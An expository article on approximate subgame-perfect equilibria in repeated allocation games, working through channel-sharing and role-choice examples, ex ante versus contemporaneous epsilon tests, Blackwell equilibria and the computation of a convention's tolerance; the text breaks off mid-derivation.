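# Approximate subgame-perfect equilibrium in repeated allocation games: when a convention is nearly self-enforcing

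## Repeated allocation games, discounting and conventions

In an allocation game, several agents choose simultaneously among a few resources or roles, each with room for only one agent, and agents who make the same choice lose. Examples include radio transmitters sharing a frequency and drivers looking for the same parking space. When the same agents play the game repeatedly, they can settle on a convention such as taking turns. A convention is self-enforcing if no agent would do better by breaking it while the others kept to it. The usual standard is subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by deviating alone, whatever has happened in the game so far. Many workable conventions fall slightly short of this standard. In an approximate subgame-perfect equilibrium, an agent may be able to gain by deviating alone, but never by more than a stated tolerance ε.

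### The game in one round

Cigler and Faltings (2014), in *Symmetric Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Resource Allocation*, start from a game with two agents and one radio channel. In each round, each agent either accesses the channel or stays off. An agent that accesses the channel alone gets 1, and an agent that stays off gets 0. If both access it, their transmissions collide and each loses c, where c > 0. In the table, agent 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

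| | Agent 2 stays off | Agent 2 accesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 stays off** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Agent 1 accesses** | 1, 0 | −c, −c |

A strategy is a best response if no other strategy would give the agent a higher payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, each of which is a best response to the rest. The channel game has two efficient Nash equilibria, in which one agent accesses the channel while the other stays off. The agent on the channel would lower its payoff from 1 to 0 by leaving, and the other would lower its payoff from 0 to −c by joining.

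Both of these equilibria treat the agents unequally, and identical agents have no obvious way to pick one. Cigler and Faltings give the example of wireless sensors from a single production line. The factory could program half to transmit in odd time slots and half in even ones, but two sensors drawn at random would be as likely to transmit in the same slots as in different ones.

If both agents must follow the same rule, the only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each agent chooses at random. If the other agent accesses the channel with probability q, accessing yields (1 − q) − qc on average and staying off yields 0. An agent will randomise only if the two are equal, so q = 1/(1 + c) and each agent's expected payoff is 0. With c = 1, for example, each agent accesses half the time. One of them gets through in half of the rounds, the channel is empty in a quarter, and in the remaining quarter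 they collide and lose 1 each, which cancels their gains.

An outside device could help by picking one agent at random each round, telling it to access and telling the other to stay off. Neither agent gains by disobeying, and each expects a payoff of 1/2 per round. Robert Aumann called this kind of arrangement a correlated equilibrium. It works here because the two agents receive different messages. A public signal, which all agents see alike (the time slot, for example), cannot by itself distinguish two identical agents in a single round, because both apply the same rule to it.

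The game extends to N agents and R identical resources. Each agent either stays off or names one resource, earning 1 if nobody else names it and losing c if somebody does. When there are more agents than resources, the efficient equilibria have R agents using R different resources while the other N − R stay off. With 16 agents and 4 channels, there are 43,680 ways to assign four different agents to the four channels, and each is an equilibrium.

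The symmetric mixed equilibrium also carries over. An agent that picks a channel must now have a chance c/(1 + c) of finding it free of the other N − 1 agents, which gives an access probability of

R · (1 − (c/(1 + c))^(1/(N−1))),

or 1 if the formula comes out above 1, in which case resources are so plentiful that everyone always tries. For 16 agents, 4 channels and c = 1, each agent accesses about 18% of the time. On average about 1.4 of the 4 channels then carry a successful transmission, and collisions again eat up the whole gain.

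*Symmetric play in repeated allocation games* (Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers, 2012) studies a harsher variant. There are as many roles as players, and the roles have different values, x₁ > x₂ > … > xₙ ≥ 0. Every player names a role. If all the names differ, each player receives the value of the role they named. If any two players name the same role, everyone gets nothing, including players whose choice was unique. An example is a pickup football match, in which nearly everyone wants to play forward, nobody wants to keep goal, and the team needs both.

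With two players and roles worth 2 and 1, the efficient equilibria give one player 2 and the other 1. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each player asks for the better role with probability 2/3, so they clash with probability 5/9. Each player's expected payoff is 2/3, less than the worse role is worth. The channel game with c = 0 is the special case with roles worth 1 and 0. In general, the two models differ in that a collision on a channel hurts only the agents involved, and an agent can always guarantee itself 0 by staying off.

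### Discounting

When the round repeats, an agent's payoff is a stream of numbers, and comparing strategies means comparing streams. The standard device is the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next round's payoff relative to this round's. If an agent earns u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on, its discounted total payoff is

u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …

An agent that earns 1 in every round has a discounted total of 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 when δ = 0.9 and 100 when δ = 0.99. Multiplying the total by (1 − δ) gives the average discounted payoff. This is the same as dividing by the sum of the discount weights, so a constant stream of 1 has an average of 1 whatever δ is (Modica, 2025, *Notes for Repeated Games*). The total and the average rank any two streams the same way, but the size of the difference between the streams depends on which one is used. When δ = 0.99, an extra payoff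 of 1 in the current round adds 1 to the total but only 0.01 to the average.

Taking turns also becomes fairer as players discount the future less. *Notes for Economics 200c* (Ali, 2011) describes a former couple, Ann and Bob, who both prefer the same one of two concerts but above all want to avoid meeting. If they go to different concerts, whoever goes to the better one gets 3 and the other gets 1. If they meet, both get 0. When they alternate and Ann goes to the better concert first, her average payoff is (3 + δ)/(1 + δ) and Bob's is (1 + 3δ)/(1 + δ), where δ is the discount factor. At δ = 0.5, Ann gets about 2.33 and Bob about 1.67. At δ = 0.99, they get about 2.005 and 1.995, so going first gives Ann almost no advantage.

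The discount factor δ can stand for impatience or for the chance that there will be a next round. Under the second interpretation, a game with δ = 0.9 has a one in ten chance of ending after each round and lasts ten rounds on average. The formulas are the same for both interpretations. Kuzmics and colleagues ran laboratory versions of both and found no difference in how people played.

### Histories, subgames and credible threats

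A history is the full record of the agents' actions and the signals they saw up to some round. With two agents and two actions each, there are four possible outcomes per round, so there are more than a million possible histories after ten rounds. A strategy for the repeated game assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every history.

An agent's strategy must specify an action after every history, even histories that cannot occur if the agent follows it. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, point out that this is not what people ordinarily mean by a plan. Their reason for the requirement is that another player deciding what to do now has to consider how the agent would respond later, including after moves that neither of them intends to make. A set of strategies therefore also describes what the players believe would happen off the expected path.

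A subgame is the game that remains after a given history. In an infinitely repeated game, every subgame has the same agents, actions and payoffs as the original, with infinitely many rounds to come. History affects later play only because strategies can depend on it.

A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if, judged from the start, no agent could raise its discounted payoff by switching strategy alone. It is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the same holds from every history onwards. In symbols, write σᵢ for agent i's strategy, σ₋ᵢ for everybody else's, and Uᵢ( · | h) for agent i's discounted payoff counted from history h. Subgame perfection requires

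Uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ | h) ≥ Uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ | h)

for every agent i, every history h and every alternative strategy σᵢ′.

Modica has an example of a threat that passes the weaker test and fails the stronger one. Player 1 picks a row and player 2 a column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 6, 6 | 0, −1 |
| **Down** | 7, 1 | 0, −1 |

The players want to sustain Up and Left, but player 1 can gain an extra point by playing Down. To deter this, player 2 threatens to play Right for ever if player 1 ever plays Down. Player 1 would then gain 1 once and lose 6 in every later round, so playing Down brings no net benefit if δ is at least 1/7. Player 2 has no reason to leave Left either, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Now suppose that player 1 plays Down anyway. Player 2 would lose a point in every round by carrying out the threat, but would get at least 1 per round by going back to Left.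 Player 2 would therefore not carry out the threat, and player 1 can work that out in advance.

The Nash test does not detect the problem because the punishment never happens if both players behave as intended, so the test never counts the payoff player 2 would lose by carrying it out. Requiring best responses after every history, including unexpected ones, rules out such threats.

Playing an equilibrium of the one-round game in every round, regardless of history, is always a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game, as Modica also notes. An agent's choice today doesn't affect what the others do tomorrow, so each agent does best by playing a best response in the current round. "Agent 1 always accesses and agent 2 always stays off" is therefore subgame-perfect in the repeated channel game for any δ. But it is as unfair as possible, since agent 2 never gets the channel, and identical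 agents still have no way of deciding which of them is agent 1.

### What "convention" means

Three literatures that bear on this subject use the word "convention", and they do not use it for the same thing.

Philosophical work on convention starts from David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969), whose account *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes as arguably the received view. Lewis was concerned with coordination problems, in which people want to fit their actions together and there is more than one way to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), he defines a regularity in a group's behaviour as a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects the others to, everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible outcomes, and everyone prefers general conformity provided that at least all but one conform. Some alternative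 regularity must also have been able to serve the same purpose, and all of this must be common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Driving on the right is the stock example. One of Lewis's own examples is a telephone call that gets cut off. If both people redial, they get a busy signal, and if both wait, they aren't reconnected. A rule that the original caller redials solves the problem.

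Allocation games fit this definition badly because each of the two agents would rather be the one using the channel, so their preferences differ. The economist Robert Sugden raised a related objection with the hawk-dove game, in which two people can fight over an item or share it. "Fight if you already hold the item, give way if you do not" is an equilibrium of that game and looks very much like a convention of property. But the holder, who fights, does not want the other party to fight too, so the players lack the general wish for conformity that Lewis's definition requires. The objection seems right for conflicts over scarce resources, and it is a reason to judge conventions in allocation games by whether anyone gains from breaking them.

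Game theorists who study symmetric games use "convention" more narrowly. *Breaking the Symmetry* (Bhaskar, 1997) models two identical players who choose at random until they happen to take different actions. A convention is the rule that uses this first difference to determine play in all later rounds. Under the bourgeois convention, each player repeats its action in every round, so whoever got the resource keeps it. Under the egalitarian convention, the players swap actions each round. The rule must treat the players alike, so if their first differing actions had been reversed, their later roles would be reversed too.

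Cigler and Faltings extend the idea to N agents, several resources and a public signal. They use the term "implementation" for the random process by which agents first arrive at different roles. A convention begins only when that process is over, and the definition does not require it to be self-enforcing. They call it an equilibrium convention only if the play it prescribes is subgame-perfect.

Danassis and Faltings (2019), in *Courtesy as a Means to Coordinate*, use "convention" to mean a behavioural rule that a designer builds into agents before they meet. Their rule is courtesy, under which an agent that collides backs off with a fixed positive probability. It governs the early competition for resources that Bhaskar's definition leaves out. They want a convention to be self-enforcing but concede that courtesy alone is not, so they add monitoring and punishment.

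In its broadest sense, which covers all of these cases, a convention is a shared rule for who uses which resource when, or for how the agents decide this. Whether and how much an agent would gain by breaking it is a separate question.

### Flip a coin, then alternate

A small convention of this kind shows how to find the number. Two agents share one channel, and a collision costs each agent c = 1. In every round each agent flips its own fair coin, accessing the channel on heads and staying off on tails, until a round in which exactly one of them accesses. From the next round on they alternate, starting with the agent that stayed off. They keep to that schedule whatever happens later, so if an agent accesses out of turn, the two collide and the schedule continues unchanged.

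The rule assumes that both agents can tell when one of them has got through. An agent that accessed the channel can tell from its payoff, but one that stayed off earns 0 whether the channel was busy or empty, so it must be able to listen.

Here is one possible run, with an out-of-turn access by agent 2 in round 5.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Payoffs | Stage of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accesses | accesses | −1, −1 | coin flips |
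| 2 | stays off | stays off | 0, 0 | coin flips |
| 3 | accesses | stays off | 1, 0 | coin flips, agent 1 gets through |
| 4 | stays off | accesses | 0, 1 | agent 2's turn |
| 5 | accesses | accesses | −1, −1 | agent 1's turn, agent 2 breaks the rule |
| 6 | stays off | accesses | 0, 1 | agent 2's turn |

Several papers study strategies close to the coin-then-alternate rule. Bhaskar likewise has players ignore any departure once a path of play has begun. In *Achieving Intertemporal Efficiency and Symmetry through Intratemporal Asymmetry*, Lau and Mui (2003) analyse a strategy they call "turn taking with independent randomizations" for a class of two-player games. Kuzmics and colleagues consider strategies in which any number of players randomise until each holds a different role and then rotate the roles.

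## What an approximate subgame-perfect equilibrium is

Approximate subgame-perfect equilibrium loosens the exact condition by the tolerance ε. A set of strategies σ is a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium if

Uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ | h) ≥ Uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ | h) − ε

for every agent i, every history h and every alternative strategy σᵢ′. The alternatives include strategies that depart from σᵢ in many rounds, because a series of small gains can add up to more than ε.

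Every convention in the channel game meets this condition for some ε. Payoffs in each round lie between −c and 1, so no deviation can gain more than (1 + c)/(1 − δ) in total, which is 20 when c = 1 and δ = 0.9. Calling a convention an approximate equilibrium therefore tells the reader little unless we also give the smallest ε for which the inequality holds.

A convention with a small ε can still be a bad one. Suppose that a collision lowers each agent's payoff by only c = 0.01 and that both agents access the channel in every round, whatever happens. An agent that deviates can do no better than stay off and get 0, a gain of 0.01 per round. This is therefore very nearly an equilibrium, yet no transmission ever gets through. Taking turns would give each agent about 0.5 per round.

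Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, apply the definition to players with limited computing power. Their players punish a deviator with random moves that they coordinate by encryption. A program that happened to contain the secret key could exploit this, so the players change keys often, and ε covers what such a program could gain before the next change. (They write the discount factor as 1 − δ, so in their notation a patient player has a δ near 0.)

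The inequality does not specify when to value the gain or in what unit to measure it, and either choice can change whether a convention counts as an approximate equilibrium.

### When to value the gain

Radner (1980), in *Collusive Behavior in Noncooperative Epsilon-Equilibria of Oligopolies with Long but Finite Lives*, studied firms that restrict output to keep prices up in an industry that lasts a fixed number of rounds. If every firm plays an exact best response, the cartel unravels from the end. In the last round, each firm produces more than its share because it has no future to protect, so no firm has a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Radner showed that firms content to get close to their best responses can keep a cartel going for any given length of time if the industry's lifetime is long compared with the number of firms. With many firms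 and a short lifetime, all the approximate equilibria are close to the competitive outcome.

Radner discounted gains back to the start of the game. If a deviation after t rounds gains G when the agent makes it, it counts for only δᵗG, and that is the amount that must not exceed ε. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, call this the ex ante version. In their own contemporaneous version, G itself must not exceed ε. They compare the two in a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

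| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The game has N + 1 rounds, numbered 0 to N. A player gets a payoff 1 higher by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. In the only exact equilibrium, both players defect in every round.

Now suppose that δ = 0.95 and both players use a trigger strategy, cooperating until somebody defects and defecting in every round after that. A player who defects before the last round gains 1 at once and then loses 2 in each remaining round. Even if only one round remains, the discounted loss is 2 × 0.95 = 1.9, which exceeds the gain. Once somebody has defected, both players defect for the rest of the game, and neither can gain by deviating. The only profitable deviation is to defect in round N, which gains 1 because there is no later round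 in which to lose anything.

| Rounds in the game (N + 1) | Last-round gain when the player makes it | Same gain discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 0.599 |
| 46 | 1 | 0.099 |
| 91 | 1 | 0.0099 |
| 201 | 1 | 0.000035 |

With ε = 0.01, the trigger strategies pass the ex ante test when N is at least 90. The temptation in the last round is the same in a game of 11 rounds and a game of 201, but measured from the start, it is smaller in the longer game.

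When ε is below 1, constant defection is the only strategy without randomisation that passes the contemporaneous test, so the trigger strategies fail. Cooperating in round N would lower a player's payoff by 1, which is more than ε, so both players must defect then. Since their play in round N is fixed, cooperating in round N − 1 also loses 1 and gains nothing later. The same argument applies to each earlier round, back to round 0. Randomising allows a little cooperation. For example, cooperating with probability 0.01 in the last round lowers a player's expected payoff by 0.01, which a tolerance of 0.01 allows.

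Radner also had an alternative definition, which Mailath and colleagues discuss in a footnote. It measures a gain at the time of the decision, as an undiscounted average over the remaining rounds. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma lasts 1,000 rounds and the players plan to cooperate for 901 rounds and then defect for 99. Defecting in the last cooperative round gains 1, which is 0.01 per round over the 100 rounds left. The plan therefore passes with ε = 0.01, even though the gain isn't valued from the start of the game.

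In an infinitely repeated game, the ex ante test eventually stops constraining the agents, because an ex ante tolerance of ε allows a gain of ε/δᵗ after t rounds, which grows without limit. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.95 and c = 1, it passes 40 after 162 rounds, and no deviation in the channel game can gain more than 40. Two agents could therefore alternate for 149 rounds and then both access the channel in every round forever. Once the collisions begin, either agent could save 1 per round by staying off. The total saving is worth 20 at that point but only 0.0096 when discounted to the start of the game, so the plan is an ex ante equilibrium with ε = 0.01.

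The contemporaneous test seems right for conventions because an agent decides whether to break a rule when the opportunity comes up, and the rounds already played don't reduce the gain. Mailath and colleagues also prefer it because the exact equilibria of games with slightly different payoffs pass it.

Any strategies that pass the contemporaneous test also pass the ex ante test with the same ε. The two tests are equivalent if there is no discounting or if ε = 0. For strategies without randomisation, they also agree in any finite game once ε is small enough. In the 91-round prisoner's dilemma, ε must be below 0.0099. Radner could get cooperation with an arbitrarily small ε only because the game grew longer as ε fell.

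### Total, average and relative gains

Let G be the gain in total discounted payoff, counted from the moment of deviation. In an infinitely repeated game, the average gain is then (1 − δ)G. The choice between total and average gain matters a great deal when δ varies. The table compares a single extra payoff of 1 with an extra 0.05 in every round from now on.

| δ | One-off gain of 1, total | One-off gain of 1, average | Gain of 0.05 per round, total | Gain of 0.05 per round, average |
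|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 0.001 | 50 | 0.05 |

As agents become more patient, the average value of a one-off gain shrinks towards zero, while its total value stays the same. A permanent advantage keeps the same average value, but its total value grows without bound. An average tolerance of 0.01 at δ = 0.999 is a total tolerance of 10, enough for an agent to get ten extra transmissions at once. Whether that counts as small depends on what might deter the agent from deviating. If deviating takes a fixed effort, the agent would weigh that effort against the total gain.

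In finite games, the conversion changes as play goes on because it depends on the number of remaining rounds. In the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, the average over the remaining rounds is that round's payoff, so the gain from defecting is 1 in either unit.

A relative tolerance limits the gain from deviating as a share of the best-response payoff. If following the convention is worth 95 and the best response is worth 100, the relative gain is 5%. This share is the same whether payoffs are totals or averages, since the factor (1 − δ) cancels, and it doesn't depend on the currency. A relative tolerance is therefore attractive for comparing conventions across games.

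The relative gain works as a measure only if zero is a meaningful baseline. If δ = 0.99 and each agent receives a subsidy of 10 per round regardless of what it does, both totals rise by 1,000. Payoffs of 95 and 100 become 1,095 and 1,100, and the relative gain falls from 5% to under 0.5%, even though no incentive has changed. Conversely, an agent that expects 0.01 and could get 0.02 has a relative gain of 50%, although only 0.01 is at stake.

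In the channel game, the relative gain (the gain from deviating divided by the best-response payoff) is often undefined, because an agent that stays off gets exactly 0. If agent 1 always accesses and agent 2 always stays off, agent 2 is playing a best response worth 0, so its relative gain is 0 divided by 0. If both always access, with c = 1 and δ = 0.9, each gets −10 and could get 0 by staying off, so the relative gain is 10 divided by 0. When the best-response payoff is negative, the ratio has the wrong sign. Suppose that running the radio lowers an agent's payoff by 0.2 per round whether or not it transmits, which is 2 in total. An agent that gets −3 and could get −2 has a relative gain of −50%, so it would satisfy any positive tolerance even though it could gain 1 by deviating. An absolute tolerance, in totals or averages, has none of these problems.

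### Neighbouring definitions

An ε-Nash equilibrium requires near-best responses only from the start of the game, so it can be far from subgame-perfect. In Modica's example of an empty threat, with δ = 0.9, player 2's threat to play Right for ever is part of an exact Nash equilibrium. But if player 1 deviates and keeps playing Down, player 2 could gain 2 per round, or 20 in total, by dropping the threat. The strategies are therefore an ε-subgame-perfect equilibrium only if ε is at least 20.

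Watson's *Cooperation in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Perturbations* (1994) uses a test that falls between the two. According to Mailath and colleagues, it requires approximate optimality only after the histories that arise when all players follow their strategies. The temptation to defect in a last round still counts, because play reaches that round. Player 2's threat passes because it never has to be carried out. The test is therefore weak for conventions that rely on punishment, since it doesn't check the punishments.

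The tolerance can also vary with the history. A function φ then replaces ε, assigning a positive number φ(h) to each history h, and no agent may gain more than φ(h) by deviating after h. A constant φ gives the contemporaneous test, and φ(h) = ε/δᵗ gives the ex ante test. Game theorists mostly study functions that decrease as the history gets longer, so that agents' mistakes shrink as play goes on. Another refinement rules out strategies along which payoffs jump in response to changes in the very distant future. Such jumps never occur in repeated games with discounting and bounded payoffs, so this refinement excludes no strategies in the channel game.

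Randomisation creates a different loophole. If an agent stays off the channel on its turn with probability 0.01, it loses a full unit whenever it stays off, but its expected loss is only 0.01, so a tolerance of 0.01 allows this. A stricter definition requires every action the agent takes with positive probability to be within ε of the best one. The choice of definition matters for a convention that tells agents to flip coins, because an agent that sees an unfavourable result may not want to obey it.

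All of these tests are easiest to apply when everyone knows the history. If an agent that stays off can't hear whether the channel was busy, the two agents may have different information after a single round. There may then be no later subgames, so subgame perfection hardly constrains them. For games of this kind, Myerson and Reny (2020), in *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games with Infinite Sets of Signals*, define a conditional ε-equilibrium, in which each player's payoff is within ε of the best achievable given any set of private signals that has positive probability. To cover events that would otherwise never happen, they slightly perturb the players' strategies and the chance moves, so that every possible action eventually gets some probability, and apply the test to the perturbed games. They call the result a perfect conditional ε-equilibrium and show that it is always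 a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium. In finite games, its limits as ε goes to zero are the sequential equilibria, the standard exact solution for players with private information.

### What happens as the tolerance shrinks

Fudenberg and Levine (1983), in *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria of Finite- and Infinite-Horizon Games*, show that strategies with a very small tolerance are close to some exact equilibrium when events in the distant future have little effect on payoffs valued from the start. They call such a game continuous at infinity. Games with discounting and bounded payoffs meet this condition. In the channel game with δ = 0.95 and c = 1, two courses of play that agree for the first 200 rounds differ by at most 0.0014 in total payoff.

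Mailath and colleagues' version of the result concerns a sequence of ex ante approximate equilibria whose tolerances shrink to zero. If the game is continuous at infinity and the strategies converge, meaning that the probability of each action after each history approaches a limit, then the limiting strategies form an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the limit is not an exact equilibrium, so that after some history an agent could gain γ > 0, discounted to the start. Far enough along the sequence, the tolerance is below γ/4, and the strategies are so close to the limit that the payoffs from following them and from deviating each differ from their limiting values by less than γ/4. The strategies may still differ a lot from the limit in remote rounds, but continuity at infinity makes the effect on payoffs negligible. The three amounts add up to less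 than 3γ/4, so the gain at the limit is also less than 3γ/4, which contradicts the assumption that it was γ. The result also covers contemporaneous equilibria, since they all pass the ex ante test.

The plan to alternate for 149 rounds and then collide for ever illustrates the convergence. As ε shrinks, the agents must put off the collisions for longer, and in the limit they alternate for ever, which is an exact equilibrium. However long the delay, an agent could still gain 20 by deviating when the collisions begin, so the contemporaneous gain stays the same as the ex ante tolerance goes to zero.

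Fudenberg and Levine also used approximate equilibria to connect finite and infinite games. They showed that the exact subgame-perfect equilibria of an infinite game are the limits of ex ante ε-equilibria of its finite versions, as those versions get longer and ε goes to zero. In the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, the trigger strategies are an exact equilibrium for any δ of at least 1/3. Every finite version has constant defection as its only exact equilibrium, so taking limits of exact equilibria would miss cooperation. But the trigger strategies are approximate equilibria of the finite versions, with an ex ante tolerance of δᴺ when δ is close to 1, and this goes to zero as N grows. Mailath and colleagues point out that the contemporaneous test wouldn't work here, since for small ε it allows only defection however long the game is. The ex ante test is therefore useful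 for this purpose, though it is a poor guide to what an agent will do late in the game.

Without continuity at infinity, the limit result can fail. Mailath and colleagues give an example in which a prize grows just fast enough to cancel out discounting. In each round two players say "take" or "pass", and the first "take" ends the game. Payoffs are discounted to the start of the game. A player who takes alone gets 1, whatever the round, and the other gets nothing. If both take in round t, each gets 1 − δᵗ/2, which rises from 1/2 towards 1 as t grows. In the exact equilibrium both take immediately, because each would always rather take one round before the other. With δ = 0.9 and an ex ante tolerance of 0.01, they can both wait until round 38 and get 0.99 each. As the tolerance shrinks they wait longer, and in the limit nobody ever takes the prize. This limit is not an equilibrium, because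 both players get nothing and either could do better by taking the prize.

This problem doesn't arise in allocation games with fixed payoffs in each round, but even for these the theorem only describes the limit and doesn't specify how small ε must be. The two agents that always collide and lose 0.01 each time have an average tolerance of 0.01, but they don't collide forever in any exact equilibrium, because either could avoid the loss by staying off.

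### Patience and Blackwell equilibrium

Results about approximate equilibria often take the form "for every ε there is a level of patience that suffices". Suppose the best deviation from a convention gains at most G in total, whatever the discount factor δ. Its average gain is then at most (1 − δ)G, so the convention is an ε-equilibrium in average payoff whenever δ is at least 1 − ε/G. With G = 3 and ε = 0.01, a δ of about 0.997 is enough. The higher δ does not improve the convention itself, and an agent can still gain as much as 3 in total by breaking it.

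Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, study a much stronger property. A Blackwell equilibrium is a single set of strategies that is an exact equilibrium for all sufficiently high discount factors. It is named after a criterion David Blackwell introduced in 1962 for decision problems with one agent. One motivation is that nobody knows a discount factor precisely, especially if it stands for the chance that the interaction will continue. Another is that a player may represent a group, such as a political party or a firm, whose members differ in patience but would all agree that the strategy is optimal if they were patient enough.

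Alternating on the channel regardless of what happens is a Blackwell equilibrium, since it is an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium for every δ. The trigger strategies in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma are also Blackwell equilibria. Strategies that require agents to randomise usually are not, because an agent is willing to randomise only between actions with exactly the same expected payoff, and whether the payoffs are equal usually depends on δ.

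A version of the coin-then-alternate rule shows the difference. Two agents with c = 1 each access the channel with probability q until exactly one gets through, and then alternate as before. For the agents to be indifferent between accessing and staying off, q has to be about 0.432 when δ = 0.9 and about 0.434 when δ = 0.99. No single q is right for all high discount factors, so no rule of this form is a Blackwell equilibrium. But if the agents use 0.434 when δ = 0.9, the best deviation is to stay off until the other agent gets through, which raises an agent's total payoff only from about 4.183 to 4.190. The rule is therefore an approximate equilibrium with a tolerance of about 0.007.

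Cavounidis and colleagues find that the same difficulty affects punishments. The folk theorem is the result that patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the others could hold them to. Its proof sometimes needs punishers to randomise, and later rounds compensate them by amounts that depend on the exact δ. In a Blackwell equilibrium with perfect monitoring, where everyone sees all past actions, punishers can mix only actions that give them the same payoff within the round. A folk theorem still holds, but the worst punishment available may be milder.

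The restriction gets tighter as players see less. If they see only a noisy public signal of one another's actions and have no public randomising device, then except in special cases the only mixed actions that can appear are equilibria of the one-round game. If each player sees only a private signal, and the signals are independent given the actions, constant defection is the only Blackwell outcome of the prisoner's dilemma.

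## Working out the tolerance of a given convention

The smallest tolerance at which a convention passes is the largest gain any agent could make by deviating after any history. There are infinitely many histories to check, but most conventions ignore nearly all of the past. Under the coin-then-alternate rule, an agent only needs to know whether anybody has got through yet and, if so, whose turn it is. Histories that agree on this lead to the same play from then on, so the gain from deviating is the same.

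### Conventions as finite machines

Burkov and Chaib-draa (2018), in *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games*, represent strategies as a machine with finitely many states. Each state determines every agent's action, or the probability of each action, and the next state depends on the current state and the actions just taken. Restricting strategies to finite machines loses little. They cite a 1988 theorem by Ehud Kalai and William Stanford that, for any subgame-perfect equilibrium and any ε above 0, some finite machine gives every player a payoff within ε of the original and is itself a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium.

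Write q for the current state and q′ for the next one. The value to agent i of following the convention from state q satisfies

Vᵢ(q) = expected value of [uᵢ + δVᵢ(q′)],

where uᵢ is the agent's payoff in the current round. There is one such linear equation per state, so the values are easy to solve for.

To find the best response, hold the other agents to the convention. Agent i then faces a decision problem of its own, in which the state determines how the others will behave. The best it can do from state q satisfies the Bellman equation

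Bᵢ(q) = maximum over actions a of the expected value of [uᵢ(a) + δBᵢ(q′)].

Value iteration is a standard way to solve the equation for Bᵢ. It starts from any guess, substitutes it into the right-hand side to get a better one, and repeats. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most δ. The tolerance is then the largest value of Bᵢ(q) − Vᵢ(q) over all agents i and all states q that some history can reach, including histories in which somebody broke the rule.

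Tit-for-tat shows why those last states matter. A player using it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Modica studies it in a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The machine has one state for each possible outcome of the previous round. With δ = 0.9, player 1's totals are as follows.

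| Previous round | Following tit-for-tat | Best response | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Only player 2 defected | 15.79 | 20 | 4.21 |
| Only player 1 defected | 14.21 | 18 | 3.79 |
| Both defected | 10 | 18 | 8 |

If both players follow tit-for-tat from the start, they stay in the first row, and neither can gain by deviating. But once both have defected, they keep defecting forever. A player who cooperated from then on would lose 1 in the first round and get 2 instead of 1 in every later round. The tolerance is therefore 8.

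Modica finds that tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium here whenever δ is at least 1/2, but is subgame-perfect only when δ is exactly 1/2. Above 1/2, the tolerance in total payoff is (2δ − 1)/(1 − δ), which grows without limit as δ approaches 1. In average payoff it is 2δ − 1, which tends to 1, the whole difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. More patience can therefore take a convention further from subgame perfection on either measure.

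### The coin-then-alternate rule in full

The coin-then-alternate rule for two agents has three states: coin flipping, this agent's turn, and the other agent's turn. The collision cost c is 1.

Once the alternation has begun, the agent whose turn it is gets 1 now, 0 in the next round, 1 in the round after, and so on, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − δ²). The other agent gets δ/(1 − δ²). When δ = 0.9, these totals are 5.263 and 4.737. Neither agent can gain by deviating at this stage, because the schedule continues regardless and an agent loses 1 by staying off on its own turn or accessing on the other's.

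While the agents are still flipping coins, a round has four equally likely outcomes.

| This agent | Other agent | Payoff now | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accesses | Accesses | −1 | Coin flipping |
| Accesses | Stays off | 1 | Other agent's turn |
| Stays off | Accesses | 0 | This agent's turn |
| Stays off | Stays off | 0 | Coin flipping |

The payoffs within the round cancel out. Half the time the flipping goes on, and the other half splits evenly between going first and going second. The value V of following the rule therefore satisfies

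V = ½δV + ¼δ · (1 + δ)/(1 − δ²) = ½δV + δ/(4(1 − δ)),

so that V = δ/(2(1 − δ)(2 − δ)). At δ = 0.9 this is 4.09.

Now suppose that the agent ignores its coin. Accessing has an expected payoff of 0 for the round, because the other agent's fair coin makes success and collision equally likely, and staying off also gives 0. The round settles the order half the time, and the agent that stayed off then goes first, which is worth 1/(1 + δ) more than going second. Staying off therefore beats accessing by δ/(2(1 + δ)), or 0.237 at δ = 0.9. An agent that follows the rule already stays off half the time, so if it stays off for certain in one round and then goes back to the rule, it gains half of that difference, δ/(4(1 + δ)), or 0.118.

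The same advantage is there in every round of flipping, so the best response is to stay off until the other agent gets through. Its value B satisfies

B = ½δB + ½δ/(1 − δ²),

which gives B = δ/((2 − δ)(1 − δ²)), or 4.306 at δ = 0.9. The gain over following the rule is

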